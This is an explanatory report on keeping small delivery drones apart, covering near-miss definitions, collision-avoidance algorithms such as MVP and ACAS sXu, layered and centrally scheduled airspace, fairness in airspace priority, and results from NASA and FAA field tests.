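Weinert and colleagues kept the old assumption that one near miss in ten may be a collision, and looked for the smallest volume that met it. That size depends on the mix of drones in the air. The smallest candidate works if most drones are small or if all sizes are equally common. If most were large, the volume would have to grow to 50 by 20 feet or 75 by 15 feet. The one-in-ten threshold was based on expert judgement, and the researchers said others should re-examine it.

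They also excluded drones carrying people, animals or safety-critical cargo such as lifesaving medical supplies, so the measure does not cover some of the deliveries that operators promote most. The drone may be no more than 12 feet (3.7 metres) tall, including any parcel hanging from a line.

The paper does not recommend how far apart two drones should stay to be well clear of each other. Research on drone separation typically uses 50 to 200 metres, according to Rahman and colleagues, while air traffic control keeps crewed aircraft about 5 nautical miles (9.3 kilometres) apart.

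It can be hard for a drone to keep far enough from crewed aircraft at low altitude. Suppose a helicopter flies at 60 metres a second straight towards a drone with a top speed of 20. To stay 610 metres away by turning at right angles to the helicopter's path, the drone has to turn when the helicopter is still about 1.9 kilometres away. Descending takes less warning. At 5 metres a second, a drone drops 76 metres in 15 seconds, while the helicopter covers about 900 metres. But a drone that starts at 90 metres would finish 14 metres above the ground, among trees and buildings.

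Edmonds (2021), in *Demonstrating an Equivalent Level of Safety for sUAS in Shielded Environments*, objects to requiring the same separation distance everywhere. A drone inspecting a power line may be so close to the structure that no helicopter would fly there, yet the proposed standards required the same separation as in open air. Edmonds warns that this could hamper utility inspection and local parcel delivery.

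### The closest point of approach

A drone can learn another aircraft's position and speed from a signal such as a helicopter's ADS-B or another drone's Remote ID broadcast, the latter as in a prototype that Mosaic ATM and its partners built for the FAA. Its software can then calculate how close the two will come if neither changes course.

Let r be the position of the other aircraft relative to the drone, and v its velocity relative to the drone. After t seconds the relative position is r + vt, and the square of the distance between them is

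|r + vt|² = r·r + 2t(r·v) + t²(v·v)

The dot in r·v means multiplying the matching components and adding the results. The distance is smallest when its square stops falling and begins to rise, which happens when the rate of change, 2(r·v) + 2t(v·v), is zero. This gives the time of the closest point of approach, and putting that time back into r + vt gives the miss distance:

t = −(r·v)/(v·v)

miss distance = |r + vt|

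If t comes out negative, the aircraft have already passed each other.

Two drones 600 metres apart fly towards each other, each at 20 metres a second, on parallel lines 10 metres apart. The relative position is r = (600, 10) and the relative velocity is v = (−40, 0). Then r·v is −24,000 and v·v is 1,600, so t is 15 seconds. At that moment the relative position is (0, 10), so the drones miss each other by 10 metres.

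If the required separation is 50 metres, the miss distance has to grow by 40 metres in 15 seconds. One drone can do this by moving sideways at about 2.7 metres a second, or both can move apart more slowly. Late detection makes the manoeuvre much harder. Drones that detect each other at 300 metres have 7.5 seconds, so one of them has to move sideways at 5.3 metres a second. At 150 metres, the required speed is 10.7 metres a second, more than half the drone's forward speed.

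Software also needs a time limit, or it would react to aircraft several minutes away. Rahman and colleagues define a conflict as a case where the miss distance is below the required separation and the loss of separation is due to begin within a set look-ahead time. In the head-on case, the drones first come within 50 metres of each other after 13.8 seconds. Software with a 10-second look-ahead would therefore do nothing for almost four seconds, leaving about 11 seconds before the drones are closest.

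When software extrapolates in straight lines, a drone that is about to turn may appear to be on a safe course. To deal with this, Rahman and colleagues suggest a traffic rule that forbids an aircraft not in conflict from turning, climbing or changing speed in a way that would create a conflict within the look-ahead time. The software can check the intended new velocity with the same formula before the drone turns.

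### Steering by geometry

The closest point of approach also shows which way to move. The Modified Voltage Potential (MVP) method, which dates from 2002, pushes a drone away from the place where the other aircraft will be at that point, rather as like electric charges repel each other. With a required separation R, a predicted miss distance d and t seconds to go, the drone adds a velocity of

(R/ε − d)/t

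The correction factor ε is slightly less than 1. Without it, a drone that moves sideways would clip the edge of the protected zone, because it reaches its closest point a little sooner. In the head-on case, moving sideways at exactly 40/15 metres a second would produce a miss distance of 49.9 metres instead of 50, and the correction adds less than a centimetre a second. At 150 metres the correction is larger, raising the sideways speed from 10.7 to about 11.2 metres a second.

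The drones' moves tend to complement each other because both calculate the same point of closest approach, each from its own side. If drone A is flying east and B will pass 10 metres to its north, A moves south. B calculates that A will pass 10 metres to its south, so B moves north. Each turns to its own right, and the two exchange only their positions and velocities.

If both drones make the full correction, they pass about 90 metres apart, almost twice the required separation. If B has a faulty receiver and flies straight on, A's manoeuvre alone still keeps them 50 metres apart. The duplication wastes a little energy, but it means the method does not depend on both drones working properly.

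The symmetry can fail when the predicted miss distance is very small. If the drones are heading for an exact collision, d is zero and the formula gives no direction. If they would miss by a few metres, satellite positioning errors could lead each drone to calculate that the other will pass to the north, and both would move south. The drones can recalculate every second or so, and in most cases one of them will detect that the geometry has changed, but they lose time.

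Rahman and colleagues studied such errors by adding random noise to the drones' positions and velocities. They found that when the predicted start of a conflict lies exactly at the look-ahead limit, the software detects it less than half the time. The software can still detect a missed conflict later, because it keeps checking as the drones approach and later checks are more likely to succeed.

They also compared MVP with a method that uses velocity obstacles. A velocity obstacle is the set of velocities that would bring a drone into conflict with another aircraft. Their version picks the smallest change in velocity that takes the drone out of this set. This leaves the drone's velocity on the edge of the set, where a small error can put the drone back in conflict. In their simulations, MVP prevented more losses of separation and left larger gaps, especially when the drones had a low relative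 speed. The velocity-obstacle method also did worse when paths crossed at shallow angles.

These results support MVP for separating two drones whose positions are known imprecisely, but they cannot show how it performs when twenty drones are avoiding each other at once and one manoeuvre causes the next conflict.

### How ACAS sXu chooses a manoeuvre

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System for small drones, ACAS sXu, relies on a table that its designers computed in advance for a very large number of possible encounters, whereas geometric methods calculate a manoeuvre during the encounter. ACAS sXu belongs to the ACAS X family, which the FAA sponsored as a successor to TCAS. MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed the small-drone version with the FAA, the research organisation MITRE and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, according to R&D World's *Airborne Collision Avoidance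 System for Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*.

TCAS tells airline pilots only to climb or descend. ACAS sXu can also direct a drone to turn, as can ACAS Xu, its counterpart for larger drones. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) gives two reasons for adding turns: these aircraft have weaker performance than airliners, and ADS-B provides the necessary position data.

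The designers treat each encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated choices whose results depend partly on chance. The model has four parts:

- a set of states, which describe the situation at a given moment, such as the positions and speeds of both aircraft
- a set of actions, such as turning left, climbing or doing nothing
- the probability that each action leads from one state to another
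- a cost for each undesirable event

"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state, not on how the aircraft got there. Collisions and near misses carry a very large penalty. Manoeuvres also carry a small penalty, because a drone that swerves at every distant aircraft cannot do its job. The best action in each state has the lowest expected total penalty, including penalties for anything that may follow.

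In an invented example small enough to solve by hand, two drones approach each other, and only their difference in height matters, measured in steps of 5 metres. If they pass at the same height, they collide, which carries a penalty of 1,000. Every five seconds the software chooses whether one drone waits or moves away. Waiting carries no penalty, but gusts may change the gap. It stays the same half the time, grows by one step a quarter of the time and shrinks by one step a quarter of the time. If the drones are at the same height, any change opens a gap of one step. Moving away carries a penalty of 5. It widens the gap by one step nine times in ten and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

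Dynamic programming solves the problem by starting at the last decision and working backwards. Suppose one decision is left and the drones are at the same height. Waiting leads to a collision half the time, and a collision has a penalty of 1,000, so the expected penalty is 500. Moving has a penalty of 5 and still leads to a collision a tenth of the time, for an expected penalty of 105, so moving is better. If the drones are one step apart in height, moving has a penalty of 5 and removes the risk of collision.

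Those results make the choice before it easy to calculate. With two choices left and the drones at the same height, moving costs 5 straight away. Nine times in ten it leads to a gap of one step, which has a future cost of 5, and otherwise it leaves the drones at the same height, with a future cost of 105. The total is 5 + 4.5 + 10.5 = 20. Waiting would cost 55. Repeating the calculation fills in the table:

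| Gap in height | Four choices left | Three left | Two left | One left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wait (9.3) | Move (12.0) | Move (20.0) | Move (105) |
| One step | Wait (6.8) | Move (6.7) | Move (5.5) | Move (5.0) |
| Two steps | Wait (2.7) | Wait (2.0) | Wait (1.3) | Wait (0) |

The rule to begin moving when three choices remain was not programmed in directly but follows from the penalties and probabilities. With four choices left, even drones at the same height are better off waiting, because a gust may separate them and there is still time to act.

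The table is the best possible only for the penalties its designers chose, and changing them changes the rule. If the penalty for moving is 20 instead of 5, the software waits until two choices remain. For drones at the same height with three choices left, this reduces the average number of moves from about 2.2 to 1.6, but raises the chance of a collision from one in 1,000 to one in 200.

ACAS sXu works on the same principle with many more variables. An encounter depends on the distance, direction, speed and height of the other aircraft, and on any manoeuvre already under way. If a designer divided seven such quantities into 20 values each, the table would have 1.28 billion states. Designers can shrink the table by computing vertical and horizontal manoeuvres separately. Some researchers have also compressed such tables into neural networks, which use less memory but are much harder to inspect.

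The heavy computation happens on the ground, long before the flight. During the flight, the system detects another aircraft, tracks it, estimates its position and speed, and issues an advisory if a collision is possible, as *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats* (2022) describes. Since the real situation rarely matches a precomputed entry exactly, the software can interpolate between the nearest entries.

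A table of costs also helps when the drone does not know exactly where the other aircraft is. For each action, the software can weight the cost at each possible position by the probability of that position, then choose the action with the lowest total. Suppose that, with two choices left in the small example, the other drone is either at the same height or two steps away. Moving has the lower expected cost once the probability that the drones are at the same height exceeds about 10 per cent. A method that used only the most likely position would not move until that probability passed 50 per cent.

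*Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025), a paper on a camera-based detect and avoid system, raises two objections to existing avoidance logic, including the ACAS family. Most of it needs special sensors that are difficult to fit on a small drone. Its designers also had large drones in mind, so the manoeuvres are fairly simple, whereas small drones in dense traffic may need a finer choice of actions. More actions could be added in principle, but each one would make the lookup table bigger.

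### How much ACAS sXu reduces near misses

Real near misses are too rare to test such a system on, so researchers simulate encounters with and without it, using flight paths from an encounter model. They then calculate a risk ratio, which compares the near misses with the system to those without it. Near misses with the system include both those it fails to prevent and any new ones its manoeuvres cause. Regulators and standards bodies have used this kind of simulation extensively, according to *Representative Small UAS Trajectories for Encounter Modeling* (Weinert, Edwards and colleagues, 2024).

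In their work on the sNMAC, Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues tested version 2 of ACAS sXu in about 300,000 encounters between pairs of drones. Because they had no flight logs, they used public geographical data to generate paths that commercial drones would be likely to fly in 15 American states and Puerto Rico. Each encounter lasted a minute. The drones started roughly 1.3 to 2.7 kilometres apart, between 100 and 400 feet above the ground, and flew at 5 to 87 knots (9 to 161 km/h).

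Without avoidance, 76.8 per cent of the encounters included an NMAC by the crewed-aircraft definition, but only 9.1 per cent included an sNMAC of the smallest size. ACAS sXu reduced the likelihood of an sNMAC by at least 95 per cent (a risk ratio of 0.05 or lower). That would leave fewer than 1,400 of the about 27,000 near misses in the simulated set. The Johns Hopkins laboratory produced the figures, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory partly checked them with a different simulator.

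This is a good result for two drones, but the 9.1 per cent does not predict the collision rate in real flights, because the researchers chose pairs of paths that came close together. Estimating actual collisions would also require knowing how often drones meet. The result does not cover encounters with helicopters, for which the relevant measure is the larger NMAC.

The share of encounters with an sNMAC before avoidance also varied by location, from 2.6 per cent in New Hampshire to 15.2 per cent in North Carolina. Weinert and colleagues warned that tests based on one or two locations would be inadequate for a safety case. They sampled each location without regard to its size, which probably gave Rhode Island too much weight and California too little. They said a complete assessment would need more encounters and a wider range of drone behaviour.

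This 95 per cent and the 99 per cent that Evans and colleagues found for planning measure different things. The planning figure is based on estimated collisions across simulated traffic in which every drone took part, while the ACAS sXu figure is based on near misses among drones that were already heading towards each other. A drone with both planning and in-flight avoidance would benefit from each, though perhaps by less than the two figures suggest, since faults and bad weather can make both fail.

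### From flight tests to current practice

ACAS sXu first flew in 2018 at Griffiss Airport in Rome, New York, in tests with drones and crewed aircraft (*UAS Airborne Collision Avoidance System Successfully Tested*, Unmanned Systems Technology, 2018). RTCA, the American body that writes standards for aviation electronics, published DO-396, its performance standard for the system, in December 2022.

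ASTM's *F3442/F3442M-23* (2023), a specification for detect and avoid on smaller drones, names ACAS sXu as its intended reference architecture but does not require manufacturers to use it. The system integrator remains responsible for meeting the requirements.

GAO found in February 2026 that the detection technologies available to drone operators generally require a person to keep the drone clear of other aircraft, although some drones have software that uses sensor data to manoeuvre automatically. At one commercial operator, staff in an operations centre watch nearby aircraft on ADS-B In and direct the company's drones away from them.

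That arrangement can work when a helicopter is several kilometres away and one person has few drones to watch. It is much less suitable for the head-on case, where the drones have 15 seconds. If a person takes five of those seconds to notice the alert and send a command, the drone has to move sideways at 4 metres a second instead of 2.7, and the same person may have another alert waiting.

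## The case for structuring the airspace under a central authority

When each company plans for itself, several may choose the shortest route through the same junction. Supporters of structured airspace want a central authority to prevent this by deciding in advance where drones may fly and how many may fly there at once. They would rather have the authority set the order than let the companies bargain over it.

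Supporters of this approach combine two proposals. The first is to structure the airspace with rules about where traffic goes, such as a height for each direction of travel, one-way corridors or zones. The second is to have one body decide who may use the airspace and when. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Altitude Wireless Networks*, describe a management system that would do both, coordinating the paths, heights and timing of flights.

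A person can support structuring the airspace without supporting central control, or the reverse. Pilots of crewed aircraft already follow a rule that puts eastbound and westbound flights at alternate levels, and they don't need a central computer to do so. A central scheduler could also assign departure times in airspace that has no layers or routes.

### Why heading layers reduce conflicts

Two drones flying at the same speed V, on headings that differ by an angle θ, have a relative speed of

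2V sin(θ/2)

Two drones flying head-on at 20 metres a second approach each other at 40. If their headings differ by 45 degrees, the relative speed is about 15 metres a second, and at 10 degrees it is 3.5. In the simple model from the first section, a pair's chance of conflict is proportional to its relative speed, so it helps to put opposing traffic at different heights.

Hoekstra, Maas and colleagues (2016), in *How Do Layered Airspace Design Parameters Affect Airspace Capacity and Safety?*, calculated the effect for N aircraft spread evenly over L layers, each open only to headings within a range α. Compared with a single layer open to everyone, the number of conflicts is multiplied by

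[(N/L − 1)/(N − 1)] × (2π/α) × [1 − (2/α) sin(α/2)]

where α is in radians. The first bracket is the effect of spreading the traffic out, which leaves fewer pairs at the same height. The rest is the effect of aligning it, which lowers the average relative speed of those pairs.

Layers change the results of the earlier 100-drone example as follows:

| Layers | Headings allowed in each | Mean relative speed | Conflicts per hour |
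|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | 92 km/h | 450 |
| 4 | Any | 92 km/h | 110 |
| 4 | A 90-degree range | 37 km/h | 44 |
| 8 | A 45-degree range | 19 km/h | 11 |

With four layers, most of the improvement comes from spreading the drones out, which would happen even if they chose layers at random. The heading rule then removes 60 per cent of the remaining conflicts.

The formula assumes that all aircraft fly at the same speed, never turn, and are spread evenly across the layers. If a depot sends most of its drones north, the northbound layer fills up and much of the benefit disappears, though Hoekstra and colleagues suggest giving busy directions more layers.

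Small drones also have little height to divide into layers. Eight layers between 40 and 120 metres would be only 10 metres apart, so a gust or a height error could put a drone in the next layer.

A further problem is that drones have to cross other layers to reach their own. In the simulations in *Three-dimensional conflict count models for unstructured and layered airspace designs* (Sunil, Ellerbroek and colleagues, 2018), climbing and descending aircraft caused most of the conflicts when each layer had a narrow heading range. This matters for short deliveries, because changing height takes up a significant share of the flight. On a 3-kilometre trip at 15 metres a second, a drone that climbs to 90 metres and later descends, both at 5 metres a second, spends 36 seconds changing height, or about 15 per cent of the flight. The table above leaves these conflicts out, so the gain from eight layers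 would be smaller in practice.

### Corridors and zones

Corridors constrain the horizontal path as well. *Integrated Take-off Management and Trajectory Optimization for Merging Control* (2025) describes a design for air taxis that stacks corridors in a rough semicircle above each take-off site. Aircraft on short trips use the outer corridors, most of which connect directly to the site. Those on longer trips join an outer corridor, then move to an inner one through a passing zone. This keeps aircraft merging from different sites out of each other's way.

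Such routes make traffic more predictable but lengthen trips and concentrate aircraft at junctions. *Sphereabout* (2025), which proposes a spherical intersection for urban air traffic, cites earlier research showing that too little structure does not scale, while too much restricts flight paths and wastes capacity. It also cites work in which combining height layers with some horizontal restrictions improved safety in constrained urban airspace.

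### The Metropolis simulations

The Metropolis project, led by Delft University of Technology with Dutch, French and other partners, tried to find out how much structure is best. Sunil, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *Metropolis*, presented the project and its preliminary results. A fuller account followed from Sunil, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of Airspace Structure and Capacity for Decentralized Separation Using Fast-Time Simulations*. They compared four designs:

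| Design | What it fixes in advance | How aircraft stay apart |
|---|---|---|
| Full Mix | Nothing, apart from physical limits such as terrain and weather | Avoidance in flight |
| Layers | Height, according to direction of travel | Avoidance in flight |
| Zones | Horizontal path, along rings and spokes around a busy centre | Avoidance in flight |
| Tubes | Path, height and speed, in a network of tubes | Reserved times at each junction |

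The simulated aircraft were small personal air vehicles, much faster than delivery drones. They flew at about 120 knots (222 km/h) between 1,650 and 6,500 feet, on trips averaging 56 kilometres. Between 2,625 and 4,875 aircraft were in the air at once over about 5,500 square kilometres. The peak density was nearly one aircraft per square kilometre, close to that of the 100-drone example. The required separation was 250 metres horizontally and 46 metres vertically. The avoidance software used MVP with a look-ahead time of 60 seconds.

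The researchers measured conflicts, losses of separation and how severe these were. They also measured energy use, noise, the spacing of arrivals and how hard the traffic pattern would be to control.

Layers performed best overall. Zones and Tubes had many more conflicts and losses of separation per flight than the two looser designs, Layers and Full Mix, because their fixed routes created bottlenecks where the routes met. Aircraft in Layers could still take direct routes, but they used slightly more energy than in Full Mix because they could not always fly at their most efficient height.

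In Full Mix, avoidance manoeuvres increased the total number of conflicts by up to about half at the higher traffic levels, but in Layers they reduced the total at every level tested.

Tubes did badly because its central planner reserved a conflict-free route for each flight without accounting for wind, which blew at 12 to 22 knots in the simulations. Aircraft drifted off schedule in a tightly packed network and had no way to avoid each other. Tubes also delayed or cancelled flights when it could not find a free route. At the highest demand level, it carried fewer flights than the other designs did at the second-lowest level.

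In a separate experiment, the researchers added between 4 and 32 rogue aircraft that changed heading and height continually and did not avoid other aircraft. Aircraft in Tubes could now change speed to avoid the rogues, but this made them miss their reserved times at later junctions and lose separation from each other. In the other three designs, the number of rogue aircraft did not affect total losses of separation. Sunil and colleagues say that wider time margins would make Tubes more robust but less efficient.

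These results are good evidence for simple height layers but little evidence about central allocation, because no central body ran any of the four designs. Even in Tubes, each flight took the shortest route that was free when it was ready to leave. The case against fixed horizontal routes may also be weaker for drones. The simulated aircraft used 1,600 take-off and landing sites spread evenly over the area, whereas delivery drones repeatedly fly from the same few depots.

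*Metropolis 2*, a summary by the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, reports that a successor project directly compared central and decentralised control and found that a hybrid of the two gave the highest safety and capacity.

### Delaying departures to match capacity

Central allocation usually means holding flights on the ground. The authority estimates how many drones a junction or landing site can handle in a given period, counts the flights due there and delays the excess.

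Suppose a junction can take 10 drones every five minutes, and operators ask to send 14, 8 and 6 drones through it in three successive periods. The authority moves four of the first 14 to the second period. That period now has 12, so it moves two to the third, which has room for them. The six moves add up to 30 minutes of delay, or about one minute for each of the 28 flights.

Air traffic authorities already allocate scarce capacity among airliners. When an American airport is short of capacity, flights scheduled earlier get the earlier arrival slots, and if an airline cancels a flight, software moves others up to fill the gap.

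A scheduler can also work with individual flight paths. In *Conflict-Free Flight Scheduling Using Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing for Urban Air Mobility*, Hemmati, Ayalew and colleagues (2025) calculate which departure delays would bring two aircraft too close together, assuming that both fly straight at constant speed. These delays form a single continuous range, and the second aircraft can leave at any time outside it.

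In the earlier example of two crossing deliveries, drone B is due at the crossing ten seconds before drone A. To stay 50 metres apart, they must reach it at least 4.7 seconds apart. B can therefore leave on time, although a delay of between 5.3 and 14.7 seconds would bring it too close to A. Under the exchange of volumes, B's supplier had to delay it by at least 80 seconds. The exact schedule avoids that delay but depends on the drones keeping to time. If A runs six seconds early, the gap shrinks to four seconds and the drones lose separation, as wind showed in Tubes.

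With more aircraft, the order in which they are scheduled also matters. Seven aircraft can depart in 5,040 orders, and ten in more than 3.6 million. Hemmati and colleagues tried every order for groups of four to seven aircraft, in a scaled-down simulation where all the routes crossed and each flight took 15 to 30 seconds. The average delay rose from 17 seconds with four aircraft to 33 seconds with seven, which was longer than the flights themselves. They also applied the method to four flights between sites around Atlanta, but that test is far too small to show that the method could manage a city's drone traffic.

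Lanes make larger schedules possible. If drones can fly only along one-way lanes, without overtaking, a scheduler only has to check that they enter and leave each lane in the same order and far enough apart, instead of comparing whole paths through the air. *Declarative Problem Solving in UAM Strategic Deconfliction* (Sterlicchio, Oddi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three lanes in a row. A slow flight enters the first lane at time 4 and takes ten time units to cross each lane. A flight twice as fast that starts at time 10 would enter the second lane just behind the slow one and overtake it there, so the scheduler rejects that start time.

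Their software describes the rules as logical statements and searches for departure times that satisfy all of them. They ran it on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, using artificial square networks of lanes and a departure window of three minutes for each flight:

| Flights | Time on a 3 × 3 grid | Time on a 5 × 5 grid |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 1,000 | 9 seconds | 17 seconds |
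| 3,000 | 83 seconds | 165 seconds |
| 5,000 | 248 seconds | Ran out of memory |

Computing time appears to grow faster than linearly in Sterlicchio and colleagues' results, although they describe the growth as linear. On the smaller grid, increasing the number of flights tenfold increased computing time 110-fold, roughly as expected if the work grows with the number of pairs of flights.

Scheduling was harder with wider departure windows. In tests on three more realistic networks, with windows of 5 to 15 minutes, the software began to run out of time or memory at about 300 flights. A more powerful computer would help, as would dividing a city into districts. Still, a central scheduler has to replan whenever a drone leaves late or the wind changes, and these tests covered only the first plan.

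### Who gets the airspace first

Any system that delays flights needs a rule for which ones wait. In the federated system, the plan filed first usually has priority. Crewed aviation has long accepted first come, first served, which makes sense when aircraft form a physical queue, but a drone operator can file a plan hours before the drone is ready to fly.

In Aviation Today's *ATM Modernization* (2023), an interviewee named Campbell warned that operators could shut others out of an area by filling it with flight plans they might never fly. Suppose a survey company reserves a block of air the night before for 10:00 to 11:00 and finishes at 10:20. Unless it releases the block, a delivery company whose customer orders at 10:25 has to fly around empty air.

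Large fleets may not always crowd out small ones. *Open Skies For All*, published by Acubed, an Airbus innovation centre, points out that inspection firms can often plan well ahead, whereas delivery and air taxi companies may not know about a flight until a customer orders it. A large delivery fleet that files honestly could therefore lose airspace to a small survey firm that files earlier. The large fleet gains an unfair advantage if it reserves airspace for orders it only expects to receive, which a big company with good forecasts can do more easily than a newcomer. Acubed also warns that large operators could monopolise scarce airspace.

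In *Fairness in Decentralized Strategic Deconfliction in UTM*, Airbus researchers Evans, Egorov and Munn simulated two delivery companies serving the same area from separate warehouses, and two air taxi companies sharing seven landing sites. They varied the traffic and how far ahead each company filed, then compared average delays on the ground. They found that differences in filing time could produce a significant imbalance in delay, which also depended on traffic levels.

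They suggest limiting how early a plan can gain priority. With a limit of ten minutes before departure, for example, a plan filed the previous night would rank no higher than one filed 15 minutes ahead. The authority would then need another way to choose between them, and a company that could file only two minutes ahead would still have lower priority.

Auctions are another possibility. Evans and colleagues object to a 2018 proposal by Skorup to auction blocks of airspace in advance, because the winner of a block could exclude everyone else, which would make fair access very hard to ensure. Computers can run auctions quickly enough for individual flights, but every operator would need the technology to bid. Charging more for busy airspace avoids the bidding, though the authority usually has no sound basis for setting the price.

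A third option is a points system, like those that allocate organs for transplant. An operator might earn points for urgency and for earlier delays. Evans and colleagues think people usually accept this more readily than a fixed ranking of users, but warn that air traffic is far more complex than the fields these methods come from.

Operators will adapt to whatever rules an authority sets. American airlines once stopped reporting delays and cancellations because they could lose their arrival slots by doing so. They reported more openly after the rules let them keep those slots for other flights. At airports that are always congested, long-term slot rules also require airlines to use a minimum share of their slots. Drone authorities could similarly penalise companies that repeatedly reserve airspace and leave it empty. Chin (2020), arguing for traffic flow management for drones, expects operators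 to behave strategically and warns that fairness is often the first thing sacrificed for efficiency.

The current exchange standard, F3548-21, has no fairness rule, and ASTM leaves regulators to decide which flights have priority and whether flights of equal priority may overlap.

The planned revision, which ASTM began work on in February 2023, could go further. Its topics include negotiation, fairness, pre-emption, in which a more important flight displaces an already accepted plan, and more freedom to let plans overlap where regulators permit it. If operators could negotiate, the survey company might give up the last 40 minutes of its block in return for priority another day.

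### Central arrangements in Europe and China

The European Union centralises information about the airspace more than decisions about who may use it. Its 2021 U-space regulation, which governs drone traffic services in designated airspace, allows a member state to appoint a single common information service provider. This provider publishes the airspace's boundaries and restrictions so that all suppliers of traffic services work from the same data. The suppliers still authorise flights and may compete for customers. When requests have equal priority, suppliers must handle them first come, first served. Operators can therefore still gain an advantage by filing early, even with a single information provider.

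China gives the state a larger role. Its interim regulations on unmanned aircraft, in force since January 2024, provide for one national platform to supervise and serve drone flights. Some cities are also developing their own systems, including Shenzhen's SILAS. Under the regulations, operators who need permission must apply to the air traffic management authority by noon on the day before, and the authority must answer by nine that evening. Many flights by small drones in designated airspace below 120 metres are exempt. A day's notice is reasonable for a planned survey, but a delivery company couldn't give it for same-day orders and would need standing approval for its routes.

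### The federated reply

Supporters of federated exchange object that if a central allocator fails, no drone in the city can get a departure time. Under ASTM's standard, a supplier's failure stops its own customers from starting new flights, but other suppliers can keep operating.

This is a stronger argument against relying on one computer than against having one authority, because a central service can also run on several computers. However, a central allocator would apply a bad rule or a software error to every flight, whereas competing suppliers might not all make the same mistake. Suppliers are still not fully independent, because they share a standard and an index.

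Cost and innovation are harder to judge. Wing expects industry to pay for competing suppliers, and expects those suppliers to adapt faster. A public authority would have to fund its system through taxes or fees, and might be slow to change it. But competing suppliers must each build and test similar software, and operators ultimately pay for the duplicated work.

*Accommodating Operational Uncertainty* notes that most designs for drone traffic already include some central functions and differ over which ones. A regulator could assign heights by heading and limit how early operators can file flight plans without taking over the scheduling, and competing suppliers could apply both rules. The case for a central scheduler is strongest where many fleets need the same junction or landing site, because delaying one flight there affects all the others, and no supplier has a reason to make its own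 customers wait for another supplier's.

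## Does advance planning keep drones apart in practice?

Most of the figures supporting plan sharing come from simulations, including the 99 per cent cut in collisions that Evans and colleagues found. Since 2019, tests with real drones have moved from staged scenarios to paid deliveries. These tests show that competing suppliers can find and remove overlaps between plans, but they provide much less evidence of how often the drones would have met if the overlaps had remained.

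### NASA's final demonstration

NASA held the last and hardest of its four capability demonstrations in urban areas of Nevada and Texas. Crews mixed live drones with simulated ones to create heavy traffic and stage conflicts safely. In Nevada, eight live and 15 simulated aircraft made over 300 flights in June 2019, according to *TCL4 UTM (UAS Traffic Management) Nevada 2019 Flight Tests*. The scenarios included sudden bad weather, an emergency at a concert, and a supplier failing while it was handling several flights.

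*Strategic Deconfliction Performance* (Rios, Homola and colleagues, 2020) analysed 327 flights from the two sites. It counted a flight as deconflicted if its plan overlapped no other plan, or if the operators had agreed to every overlap. By that definition, 311 flights (95 per cent) were deconflicted, which just met NASA's threshold. The other 16 formed eight conflicting pairs, all of them simulated.

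However, more than half of the flights (185 of 327) involved agreed overlaps, in which two drones had permission to use the same air at the same time. Something other than planning had to keep those drones apart, probably equipment on board. Some suppliers had also taken shortcuts, such as software that accepted every request to overlap from a simulated aircraft. The 95 per cent figure therefore shows that suppliers usually completed the exchange of messages, but not that planning had separated 95 per cent of the flights.

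In seven of the eight conflicting pairs, both flights belonged to customers of the same supplier. Rios and colleagues suspect that some suppliers checked new plans against their competitors' flights but forgot to check them against their own customers' flights. The mistake is easy to fix, but the shared index would not detect it.

Urgent flights caused more trouble. The researchers looked at 21 flights that had either priority or permission to enter a closed area. When suppliers announced these urgent flights, 64 ordinary flights had overlapping plans. Fifteen still overlapped when the urgent flight began. NASA had wanted more than 90 per cent of affected flights to replan in time, but it classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the test schedule rarely allowed the intended five minutes' warning.

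In one case, a live drone took off on a plan that overlapped a simulated drone's plan, without an agreement. A few minutes later, a public safety exercise closed the surrounding area at short notice. The live drone had permission to enter and flew there without updating its plan. The simulated drone had no permission to stay, and could leave only by descending through the live drone's volumes. The live drone's operator had not followed the procedure, which forced the simulated drone's operator to break it too. Safety staff at the test range kept the aircraft apart throughout, regardless of what the software did.

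The analysis does not report how much of the time drones stayed inside their volumes. Its 327 flights also exclude any with a reported abnormal state, such as an emergency, and those are the flights on which a plan is most likely to fail.

### The FAA field test

The FAA's field test, which finished in April 2023, was the first of these trials to use the ASTM standard and the first to forbid overlaps between flights of equal priority. Six suppliers took part at sites in New York, Virginia and Texas. The organisers scripted as little as possible, so operators had to react to other flights and closures as they appeared. In the final weeks there were 197 flights in New York and 147 in Virginia and Texas, again with a mixture of live and simulated drones.

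Traffic was heavy in places. Up to 18 drones shared one of New York's two operating areas, each about 39 square kilometres. At the other site, six drones flew within about half a square kilometre. That is roughly 12 times the density of the 100-drone example in the first section, though with far fewer pairs of drones.

Before take-off, most operators got a plan accepted on their first attempt because their screens already showed everyone else's plans. Changing a plan later was slower. When a higher-priority flight forced a change, replanning took an average of 74 seconds in New York and 162 seconds in Virginia and Texas, and one change took 12 minutes. Some suppliers' software could not replan a flight in the air, so the operator had to land first. The FAA warns that the test crews' habits and problems with data collection affected these times.

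In Virginia and Texas, airspace closures and warnings created 36 conflicts with flight plans but led to three new plans. More than half of the notices were only advisory, which may partly explain why there were so few new plans.

The field test also recorded how often flights departed from their plans. Test crews deliberately caused some of these departures, so only the unintentional ones are informative.

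| | New York | Virginia and Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Flights analysed | 105 | 255 |
| Left their plans deliberately | 36 (34%) | 16 (6%) |
| Left their plans unexpectedly | 5 (5%) | 34 (13%) |
| Average delay before other suppliers knew | 1.1 seconds | 2.1 seconds |
| Delay in the slowest 5% of cases | Over 4.5 seconds | Over 7.3 seconds |
| Longest delay | 272 seconds | 84 seconds |

The usual causes in Virginia and Texas were drones straying out of their volumes, flights overrunning their time slots, and failures of the suppliers' software. New York's 5 per cent is the share of flights that strayed, whether the drone left its volume for five seconds or never came back. It therefore doesn't show that drones can stay inside their volumes 95 per cent of the time, as the standard requires, though the FAA suggests it may.

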